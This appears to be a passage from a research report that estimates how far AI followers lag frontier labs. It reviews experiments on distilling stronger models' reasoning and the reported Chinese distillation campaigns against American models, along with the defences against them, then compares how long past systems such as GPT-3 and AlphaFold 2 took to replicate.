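| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.0 | −4.4 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.7 | −1.8 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.4 | +1.6 | No estimate |

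If Kimi K2.6 used about as much compute as K2.5, Moonshot passed GPT-5 after 8.4 months with an eleventh of GPT-5's compute. A catch-up rate of 10× a year predicts that it would have needed a fifth. The full lag formula also depends on the leaders' compute in April 2026, which is unknown. If that had grown 5× a year from GPT-5's level, Moonshot would have had about 3 percent of it, and the formula would predict a lag of 11 months behind GPT-5's score instead of 8.4.

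The two followers therefore used about a fifth and less than half of the predicted compute. Converting the savings into yearly catch-up rates would give nearly 4,000× for DeepSeek and 32× for Moonshot, and the first figure is clearly absurd. More likely, both companies had a one-time efficiency advantage, which corresponds to a *k* below 1. They may have had better methods, learned from the outputs of stronger models, or trained specifically to do well on the tests.

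Errors in the estimates could also account for much of the difference. If GPT-5 used half as much compute as Epoch AI guesses, Moonshot's saving would be 5.7×, close to the prediction. Both followers are among the most successful, so a new project should not plan on doing as well.

Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, published by Epoch AI, reached a compatible conclusion in a different way. Ho tentatively guessed that learning from stronger models shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but does not close it. He doubted that a lab with so much less compute could make up the rest by inventing or copying methods.

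Ho asked whether such a lab could compete at the frontier, while the formula estimates how far behind it would be, but his answer can still serve as a check. A catch-up rate of 3× mostly reflects pre-training and leaves out most of the gain from stronger models' outputs. If those outputs make the follower three times as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute shrinks to about 3.3-fold, and the lag is 5.3 months. That lag is close to those on the general indexes, although "several times" could also mean a factor of two or five, which would give 7.1 or 3.1 months.

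Ho also guessed that the capability gap between Chinese and American labs has not changed much because the ratio of their overall compute hasn't either. The formula would predict this, but Ho's guess is weak evidence for it because he had good data only for final training runs, where the gap in compute had grown somewhat.

Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years and may well widen, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls limit China's access to chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. At a catch-up rate of 10×, a follower with 7 percent of the leader's training compute would be about eight months behind. If its share then fell to 3.5 percent, it would be more than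 ten months behind.

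## Experiments on training from a stronger model's outputs

Followers catch up faster by training on the outputs of stronger models. In experiments, training on a few billion tokens of a strong model's written reasoning has given weaker models most of the strong model's skill at mathematics, but less of its scientific knowledge. Estimates of how much compute this saves on broad ability are still largely guesses.

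### What the follower needs from the teacher

In strict distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. After the words "the patient has a", the teacher might give 30 percent to "fever", 20 percent to "cough" and tiny amounts to thousands of other words. Training minimises

−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*),

where *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for the word *w*, *q*(*w*) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Each position in the text then carries information about many words instead of one.

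The follower usually needs the teacher's weights to get these probabilities, but may not need the probability of every token. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) tests keeping the probabilities of only 15 tokens per position, or 0.01 percent of the vocabulary. Storing these probabilities in advance cut the time per training step by 38 percent, because the teacher no longer had to run alongside the student.

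Training on written answers requires only the teacher's text. The follower sends prompts to the teacher, collects the replies and trains its own model to reproduce them, including the reasoning if it is visible.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher provides probabilities for each token. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) explains that this is attractive because a student that has seen only the teacher's text is unprepared for the situations its own mistakes create. The usual methods require both models to divide text into the same tokens. According to *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026), the developers of KAT-Coder-V2 used on-policy distillation to merge five specialised coding models into one.

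A stronger model can also grade answers or build training tasks. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) had a weaker model write programs and discarded those that failed test cases from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Form | What the teacher must provide | Possible through a text-only paid service? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities for many possible next tokens | No |
| Training on answers | Finished text | Yes |
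| Training on reasoning | The full reasoning as well as the answer | Only if the service shows it |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for text the student wrote | No |
| Grading and building tasks | Verdicts, problems or test cases | Yes |

### Imitation before reasoning models

Early attempts to learn from a stronger model's written answers were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and academic subjects, the trained models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy.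 For example, one model's answer about reinforcement learning had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better than imitating it broadly. A student model trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to Wikipedia-style questions came close to ChatGPT on a test of similar questions. Using a larger base model also improved results far more than adding chat data did, so Gudibande and colleagues advised developers of open models to work on better base models rather than on imitation.

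Reasoning models changed this in two ways. They write out their working, so a student model can learn habits such as checking a result or trying another approach. Reasoning data is also largely mathematics and programming problems, so developers can check the answers automatically and discard wrong ones before training. Base models and datasets had improved by then too, so reasoning is probably not the whole explanation.

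### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The best-known experiment is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which trained open base models from Alibaba and Meta on about 805,000 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. That is nearly 30 times the largest dataset in the 2023 study but less than a thousandth of a modern base model's pre-training data. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the dataset would cost $43,000, plus the cost of the wrong answers that DeepSeek discarded.

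The table shows percentage scores for R1 and its Qwen2.5 students. AIME is a difficult American school mathematics competition, and MATH is an easier set of competition problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
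| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The smallest student model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on MATH, 83.9 percent to 74.6 percent, but scored far below it on GPQA, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score about 25 percent.

DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training of these student models on written samples, although Epoch AI says they learned from R1's token probabilities. A follower could therefore have trained a model the same way through a paid service that showed the full reasoning.

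### Why the saving looks larger on MATH

Epoch AI estimates that the students needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times less than those with the same MATH scores. One likely reason for the larger reduction on MATH is that mathematics and programming made up 92 percent of DeepSeek's tokens, while the science and engineering category made up about 1 percent. As in the 2023 study, the students improved most on what their data covered.

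GPQA also requires more factual knowledge. Training on written reasoning can help a student model use facts it has already learned, but 4 billion tokens, nearly all on other subjects, cannot add much chemistry or biology. Small models also have less capacity to store such facts.

Converting scores to compute can also exaggerate the difference. Suppose a distilled student gains 15 points on each of two tests. If ordinary models gain 20 points on the first test for every tenfold increase in compute, the student's gain is equivalent to using about 6 times the compute. If they gain only 5 points on the second, it is equivalent to using 1,000 times the compute. A very large estimated saving may therefore be partly due to extra pre-training being an inefficient way to improve on that test.

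The 32-billion-parameter student may have taken about as much compute to make as R1. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so by that measure the student is only slightly smaller. If Alibaba trained the student's base model on as much text as Qwen2.5-72B, that training took nearly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as R1. One pass through the 4.3 billion tokens of distillation data adds only 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Distillation saved only the compute needed to run reinforcement learning on the student itself.

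### Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a more useful case for a new project because the Allen Institute for AI did its own pre-training and published every stage. The institute trained a 32-billion-parameter base model, then used about 2.3 million examples to teach it to reason, many of them written by DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Two other kinds of post-training followed.

| Olmo 3 32B after | AIME 2024 | GPQA | IFBench (following exact instructions) |
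|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 73.5 | 55.7 | 37.0 |
| Preference training | 76.0 | 57.6 | 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 76.8 | 58.1 | 47.6 |
| Longer reinforcement learning | 80.6 | 56.7 | 68.1 |
| *Qwen3 32B, for comparison* | 80.8 | 67.3 | 37.3 |

Olmo stopped benefiting from imitation after the first stage of training. When Ettinger and colleagues trained it on further reasoning from Qwen3 32B, it got worse. The same material helped when they paired each answer with a much worse one from a tiny model and trained Olmo to prefer the better one. Reinforcement learning then improved performance further, and it was still rising when they stopped for lack of compute. None of these steps improved Olmo's GPQA score much.

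Epoch AI cites Olmo 3 as outperforming the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, and treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. But Ettinger and colleagues, who developed Olmo 3, say only that it narrows the gap to Qwen3 32B. The final version beats Qwen3 32B on 7 of the 16 tests in their main comparison and is well behind on GPQA. They also believe that Alibaba distilled its smaller Qwen3 models from its largest one. If it did the same for Qwen3 32B, the comparison is between two distilled models and cannot show how much distillation saved.

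### When distillation beats ordinary training

The benefit of distillation depends on how much compute the student has. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned by matching the teachers' probabilities. An equation fitted to the results predicts a student's error from its size, the amount of text it trains on and the teacher's error. The teacher's size and training time affect the student only through the teacher's error.

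Distillation beat ordinary pre-training when compute was limited, but ordinary pre-training always caught up given enough compute, and the amount needed rose with the student's size. If the developer also had to train the teacher and would use it for only one student, ordinary pre-training was better at any compute budget.

A follower has an advantage because someone else has paid to train the teacher model. But for a model of a given size, this advantage shrinks as the follower's own training budget grows. The experiments used small models without reasoning training, so it is unclear how quickly the advantage would shrink at 10²⁵ FLOP.

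Busbridge and colleagues also found that improving the teacher eventually made the student worse, because the student could no longer model it well. Other researchers have found the same problem with reasoning. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025), students with up to 3 billion weights did not consistently benefit from long reasoning or larger teachers. Mixing long and short examples worked better. In *AgentArk* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion weights stopped improving as it got more teachers and data, while one with 8 billion gained modestly from extra teachers.

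The teacher with the highest scores may not be the best choice, even for a larger student. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the strongest of four teachers was the least effective. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares two teachers with similar scores and finds that the one whose reasoning was more like the student's gave better results. These experiments used models with only a few billion weights, and a national project's main model would probably be a hundred times larger. The limits on small students would therefore mainly affect the cheap versions the project made for everyday use, but choosing a compatible teacher could still matter for the main model.

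### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also gave Qwen2.5-32B more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher model. It reached 47.0 percent on AIME and 55.0 on GPQA, compared with 72.6 and 62.1 for the distilled version of the same base model. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) finds that distillation can outperform this kind of reinforcement learning even with a small number of examples.

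*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite of DeepSeek's result, with reinforcement learning beating distillation on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Different training data and reinforcement learning methods could explain the disagreement. On the 32-billion-weight model, for instance, one standard reinforcement learning recipe did poorly, possibly because its problems were too easy, while a better recipe beat distillation. DeepSeek's result therefore shows that distillation can be much better when the teacher is strong and the dataset is large, but not that it is always better.

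Reinforcement learning and distillation may also improve different things. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts, leading by about 9 points on one mathematics test at 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, while distilled models could solve problems that their base models could not.

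*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) attributes this wider range to new knowledge. It compares DeepSeek's distilled student with a model trained only on the teacher's answers to questions the base model could already answer correctly, and concludes that new reasoning patterns alone do not widen the range. This may be why a few examples can noticeably improve a model's reasoning, while passing on a teacher's broader abilities takes far more data.

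On-policy distillation seems to behave more like reinforcement learning. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), it raised every small student's single-attempt score but hardly changed which problems the student could solve given many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes that reinforcement learning is limited in this way, and cites work in which longer, carefully controlled training widened the range of problems models could solve.

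The obvious approach for a follower is to combine distillation with reinforcement learning. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) describes a small model that solved many more problems after distillation, then gained another 7 points on average from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to its distilled models, although it expected a substantial benefit. A follower that only copies outputs would therefore miss a good part of the available improvement.

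### Unfamiliar and long tasks

Training a model to copy answers can also make it worse at other tasks. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained copies of the same base models on the same data, some to imitate solutions and others with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved performance across many subjects, while imitation sometimes caused the models to lose general abilities.

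Long agent tasks, in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again, are even harder because a small early mistake can put the student in a situation the teacher's examples don't cover. On-policy distillation is meant to address this, but it needs the teacher's token probabilities, which a text-only service does not provide. A follower could instead ask the teacher for written corrections or run its own reinforcement learning.

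The student also learns less when it cannot see the teacher's full reasoning. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student completed 41.5 percent of web-browsing tasks after training on full reasoning and 33.6 percent after training on actions alone. Training on reasoning that was cut off partway through was worse than training on none, with 26.8 to 31 percent of tasks completed. Rewritten reasoning lowers scores less, at least on ordinary questions. In *Compress-Distill* (2026), one student scored 86.6 percent after training on the original reasoning, while students trained on shortened versions scored 82 to 83 percent.

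Better methods may reduce what is lost when a stronger model's reasoning is hidden. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) presents a way to learn from a frontier model's actions without its reasoning, and finds that this works better than imitating the reasoning and then using reinforcement learning. On seven unfamiliar sets of search tasks, the students also did better than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Hidden reasoning therefore makes distillation harder but does not prevent it, even for agents.

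### Can a student equal its teacher?

A student model can match or beat its teacher on some tests. Busbridge and colleagues observed students with a lower error than their teachers, and the final Olmo 3 scored 80.6 percent on AIME 2024, against 79.8 for R1 in DeepSeek's own tests. That lead is smaller than the 2.3-point difference between two scores for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, which got 72.6 in DeepSeek's tests and 70.3 in those of Ettinger and colleagues. Olmo 3 therefore roughly matched one of its teachers in mathematics, but it needed its own reinforcement learning to do so, and it remained about 15 points behind on GPQA. None of these experiments shows a student matching a much stronger teacher on every test.

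Good evidence supports several-fold savings for reasoning with checkable answers, but the evidence for broad ability is much weaker. Besides Olmo 3, Epoch AI points to OpenAI's mini models, which plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But the same kind of measure made the 2023 student models look as good as ChatGPT, and the mini models often do worse on factual recall.

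Training on a stronger model's outputs could plausibly reduce the compute needed for broad ability by a factor of two or three. Testing this properly would require training two models with the same total compute, one with an outside teacher and one without, and comparing them on unpublished tests of knowledge and long tasks. A project that planned on a threefold saving but got a twofold one would need 50 percent more compute than it had budgeted.

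## Reports of large-scale distillation and the defences against it

American companies and security agencies have accused six Chinese developers of large-scale training on the outputs of American models. The evidence that this happened is fairly good, but nobody has measured how much it shortened the followers' lag. A rough calculation suggests a few months. The leaders' defences had not stopped the practice by mid-2026, but a public project could not adopt it without breaching its contracts.

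### Anthropic's account

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The table shows the figures from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The token estimates assume 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, a guess by Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

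| Company | Exchanges | Implied tokens | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Agentic coding, tool use |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses and request data, which pointed to particular DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

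Outsiders cannot check any of this, because Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and used the case to argue for controls on chip exports to China, a link that a commentary from Fudan University also points out. Still, the accusation is specific, and other companies have reported similar activity. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Google found a single campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning but did not name the culprits.

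### The American government's account

In September 2026, three American security agencies extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, allege that the six companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is evidence of effort but only weak evidence of how much the models improved.

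Some details in the advisory are also hard to believe. The agencies list models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to use.

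The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, because there was too little time. scaling01 counts 37 days between the two launches. Moonshot must have finished pre-training by the time Fable 5 launched, but if MiniMax could switch to a new Claude model within a day, Moonshot could probably have added some Fable data late in post-training.

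Better evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own publications. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and using them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that the practice is common and that researchers have often been open about it, but they provide little evidence of how much it has contributed to the capabilities of the best Chinese models.

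The models' outputs are weaker evidence of distillation. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's reasoning. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of word choice suggesting that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but is unsure how much weight the analysis deserves. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

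### The Chinese defence and the law

PC Gamer, in *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*, reports that the Chinese embassy called the White House's accusations "pure slander". A US official told Reuters that in private talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials instead defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

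Distillation is a standard technique. Leading labs use it to make cheaper models from their own large ones, and Anthropic calls it legitimate. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, says it "plays a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). He objects to distillation that is large-scale, covert and meant to steal proprietary technology. American labs are also in an awkward position to complain, because artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes.

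Distillation is not in itself illegal, but the main providers restrict it by contract. OpenAI's terms limit the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, calls breaking such terms a contractual violation. She adds that a developer who recreated a competitor's training data this way might also be acquiring trade secrets by improper means, an argument that seems largely untested. Lambert says American academics and open-model builders used to worry about the terms too, but no provider took action against the smaller ones.

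### How much it helped

Views on distillation's importance vary widely. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has said that nobody had measured distillation's effect on the gap well, and that still appears to be true in December 2026.

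According to CNAS, outsiders cannot measure how much distillation helped a Chinese model by training it with and without the distilled data. They have neither that data nor the rest of the training data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are also inconclusive. The Chinese models' weakness on abstract puzzles could mean that they copied the skills that are easiest to copy, but it could equally mean that their developers concentrated on the skills customers pay for.

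CNAS nevertheless infers that distillation must be worthwhile, since capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not otherwise invest in it. That is probably right, but the benefit need not be large. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, which would have cost $1 million at the previous section's assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Even a modest improvement would have justified that expense.

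A hundred billion tokens is still a lot of post-training data, over 20 times what DeepSeek used to train its R1 students and five times the 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's imitation stage. Lambert thinks the amount MiniMax and Moonshot took could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But the useful amount may be much smaller, because successive steps of an agent task often repeat the same text, and developers discard poor answers. Lambert considers DeepSeek's share of 150,000 exchanges negligible. It is less than a fifth of the number of samples DeepSeek used for the R1 students.

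Lambert does not consider distillation a crucial factor overall. In the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, he and Brand discuss the technology analyst Ben Thompson's contrary view that the growth of reinforcement learning makes distillation more important, because strong models can grade a follower's attempts. Lambert replies that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, so grading them with a top model would be far too slow and expensive. Cost may be less of an obstacle than he suggests, since grading 30 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each would cost $30 million at the same assumed price, which a large company could afford. His doubts about speed, and about whether a stronger grader would help much, are more persuasive.

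Most other analysts who have written about this side with Lambert. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the primary factor. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren Millidge calls the effect oversold and doubts that losing access would massively hamper Chinese labs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would cause a temporary setback, worst for independent labs, which don't have the in-house data that big technology companies do. The investment firm Sequoia Capital gives distillation more credit in *America's Open-Model Paradox*. It believes distillation shortens the costly last stretch between a strong base model and a near-frontier system, and so accounts for a meaningful share of Chinese open models' lead over American ones.

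The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how much further behind followers would be without distillation. Suppose that training on stronger models' outputs cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of two or three, as the laboratory evidence plausibly suggests. If the leaders' compute grows 5× a year and the catch-up rate is 10×, losing that saving would add between two and three and a half months to the lag. At a catch-up rate of 3×, it would add three to five months. A follower that was six months behind would therefore be eight to eleven months behind. Lambert's guess that distillation gains a follower "a few months on a specific domain" is similar in size but narrower in scope.

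The true loss could be smaller, because a follower that lost access to closed models could still learn from open ones. It could also be larger, because if every follower lost access at once, the open models would improve more slowly too, and the catch-up rate might fall.

### Do the defences work?

Leading developers now hide most of their models' reasoning. OpenAI does so by default, and Google stopped showing Gemini's; Lambert thinks it probably did so for fear of distillation. Hiding the reasoning should hinder distillation, since student models in the experiments learned less when they could not see all of it, and Lambert says that answers without it are very hard to train on. But Anthropic and the three agencies all report attempts to recover hidden reasoning, and CNAS considers American models still vulnerable. These measures have probably made distillation harder without ending it.

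Account checks have also had mixed results. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational, security research and start-up accounts, and its detection of MiniMax's campaign shows that monitoring can work. Yet the agencies say that Zhipu had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. OpenAI released that model in April, two months after Anthropic had warned the whole industry in its report. Lawfare reports that Chinese users have been able to buy unofficial access to Claude for 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Access would probably cost more if the checks had made it scarce.

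Providers can also make their outputs less useful for training. The agencies recommend subtly altering replies to suspected distillers, and Anthropic is developing safeguards of this kind. Nobody appears to have published evidence on how well they work against a real company. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers, and Toner warns that many of the possible defences are likely to flag legitimate users.

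Each provider sees only part of the traffic, so companies and governments are trying to pool what they know. Privacy commitments limit what they can share. Amazon, for example, promises its cloud customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the companies whose models they use.

Legal and trade measures are at an early stage. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish unauthorised distillation, and the State Department has asked American diplomats to raise the issue abroad, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Lambert expects limits on chip sales to have far more effect than attempts to stop distillation. Anthropic argues that chip controls limit distillation too, but they restrict pre-training and reinforcement learning much more, because the copying step takes very little compute. Training a model of R1's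 size once on 100 billion tokens requires about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or half a percent of R1's total training compute.

Kratsios predicted in April that models built on distillation would lose ground as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The best open models have not fallen further behind on the general indexes since then. Either the defences have had little effect so far or distillation matters less than Kratsios thinks, but the lag alone is not enough to tell which.

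### What a law-abiding follower could use

A public project should assume it cannot train its main model on GPT or Claude outputs without a licence. Toner says people largely accept academic distillation as long as the resulting model does not compete commercially with the provider's. A national model for businesses and public services would be hard to fit into that exception.

Open-weight models are the obvious substitute for closed ones as a source of training data. The American company Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently, then used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start its post-training. Olmo 3 also learned from text generated by open models. Holding the weights also gives a follower access to the model's full reasoning and token probabilities. The follower would still have to check each model's licence. Tencent's earlier licences, for example, barred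 users in the European Union, Britain and South Korea, where a public follower might well be based.

An open teacher is already some months behind the frontier. If it trails by five months on release and the follower needs three months to collect data and train, a follower that matched its teacher would be eight months behind. To do better, the follower would need a stronger base model or more reinforcement learning of its own. The teacher does not have to be the strongest model available. Lambert says that the best open dataset of reasoning examples still relies on QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model, because researchers have struggled to get better results from stronger teachers.

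The follower could also try to buy training rights. Sequoia Capital proposes that frontier labs sell them to vetted companies in Western and allied countries, with limits on which skills the buyers may copy and perhaps a delay behind the frontier. It suggests that the US government could eventually make such access a condition of large AI contracts. A group of countries that bought a lot of AI services could bargain for the same access. However, no leading lab appears to have offered such a licence to a would-be competitor.

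Relying on Chinese open models carries political risks from both China and the United States. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, while Lambert and Brand describe talk in Washington of restricting the use of Chinese open models in the United States. If the agencies are right, these models also contain skills taken from American ones, so a US government that wanted to stop this might pressure allies that use them as teachers. A project could keep using the weights it had already downloaded, but its teacher would become increasingly outdated without new releases.

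## How long it took to rebuild known systems

The quickest rivals have matched famous AI systems within four to seven months of their announcement, but they already had most of the chips, staff and software they needed. Others took up to two years or never succeeded. Each attempt is a rough natural experiment in how much published information helps, because the copier knew some things about the original and had to work out the rest.

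### GPT-3

OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's design and training settings, but OpenAI kept the weights and training software private and sold access to the model. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, traces how GPT-3 and eight similar models spread up to 2022.

By December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, DeepMind had built Gopher, a better model than GPT-3. It kept Gopher secret for another year, so to outsiders the lag looked like 19 months. A team at Meta was the first to set out to copy GPT-3 and succeed. Its model, OPT-175B, came out 23 months after GPT-3 and scored about 2 percent lower on average across 14 tests.

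| Estimate | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the saving came from Meta's newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Meta worked on its copy for only about 78 days of the 23 months.

Compute was the main obstacle for everyone else, followed by experience in training very large models. Rethink Priorities estimates that a typical project spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a range of 3 to 81 times. Skill could partly make up for a smaller budget. Four people with two years' combined experience of large models could probably have copied GPT-3 with a computing budget of about $10 million, while only the top three to seven labs had the staff and hardware to do it with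 $2 million.

EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to copy GPT-3 but only reached 20 billion weights, against GPT-3's 175 billion. Reusing OpenAI's published settings saved it about a month, but the lack of open training software delayed it by about two months, compared with about two weeks for Meta. Missing details seem to slow inexperienced teams the most.

No university, government lab or very small company is known to have built a model like GPT-3 on its own in those two years. The company Hugging Face developed BLOOM, a similar open model, with academic partners and about €3 million of computing from French research agencies. BLOOM is probably the closest precedent here for a jointly run public project.

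### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. DeepMind presented its results at a conference in late 2020, months before it published the method. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five features that DeepMind described there. One was a network with two tracks, one for the protein's sequence and one for the distances between its parts, which repeatedly exchange information. DeepMind had not yet disclosed the exact architecture or the error measure used in training.

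The team, led from the University of Washington, tried many ways of connecting the tracks. Its best two-track network beat every system at the conference except AlphaFold 2. Adding a third track for three-dimensional coordinates improved it further. The team published the resulting system, RoseTTAFold, in July 2021, on the same day as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 paper.

Reading from a chart, Epoch AI puts RoseTTAFold's average accuracy at 80.3 percent, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. It estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. Missing knowledge may explain only part of the accuracy gap. Baek and colleagues had too little chip memory to try larger models, and DeepMind reported using days of computing for a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold's network needed about ten minutes.

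After DeepMind published the details, another team got much closer. *OpenProteinSet* describes a copy that scored 73.8 on 90 test structures, well within the margin of error of AlphaFold 2's 74.6. DeepMind had still not released its training code or data (*AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*), so the team had to recreate both. It used AlphaFold 2's own weights to generate some of the training examples because doing everything from scratch would have cost too much. The training data ran to December 2021, so the copy came at least a year after the conference.

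### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI revealed even less about its first reasoning model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's written reasoning. Two charts show the model's score on a mathematics competition rising with more training and with more time to think. OpenAI published several full examples of the reasoning but hid the reasoning from customers, partly to protect its competitive advantage. It did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or the amount of compute.

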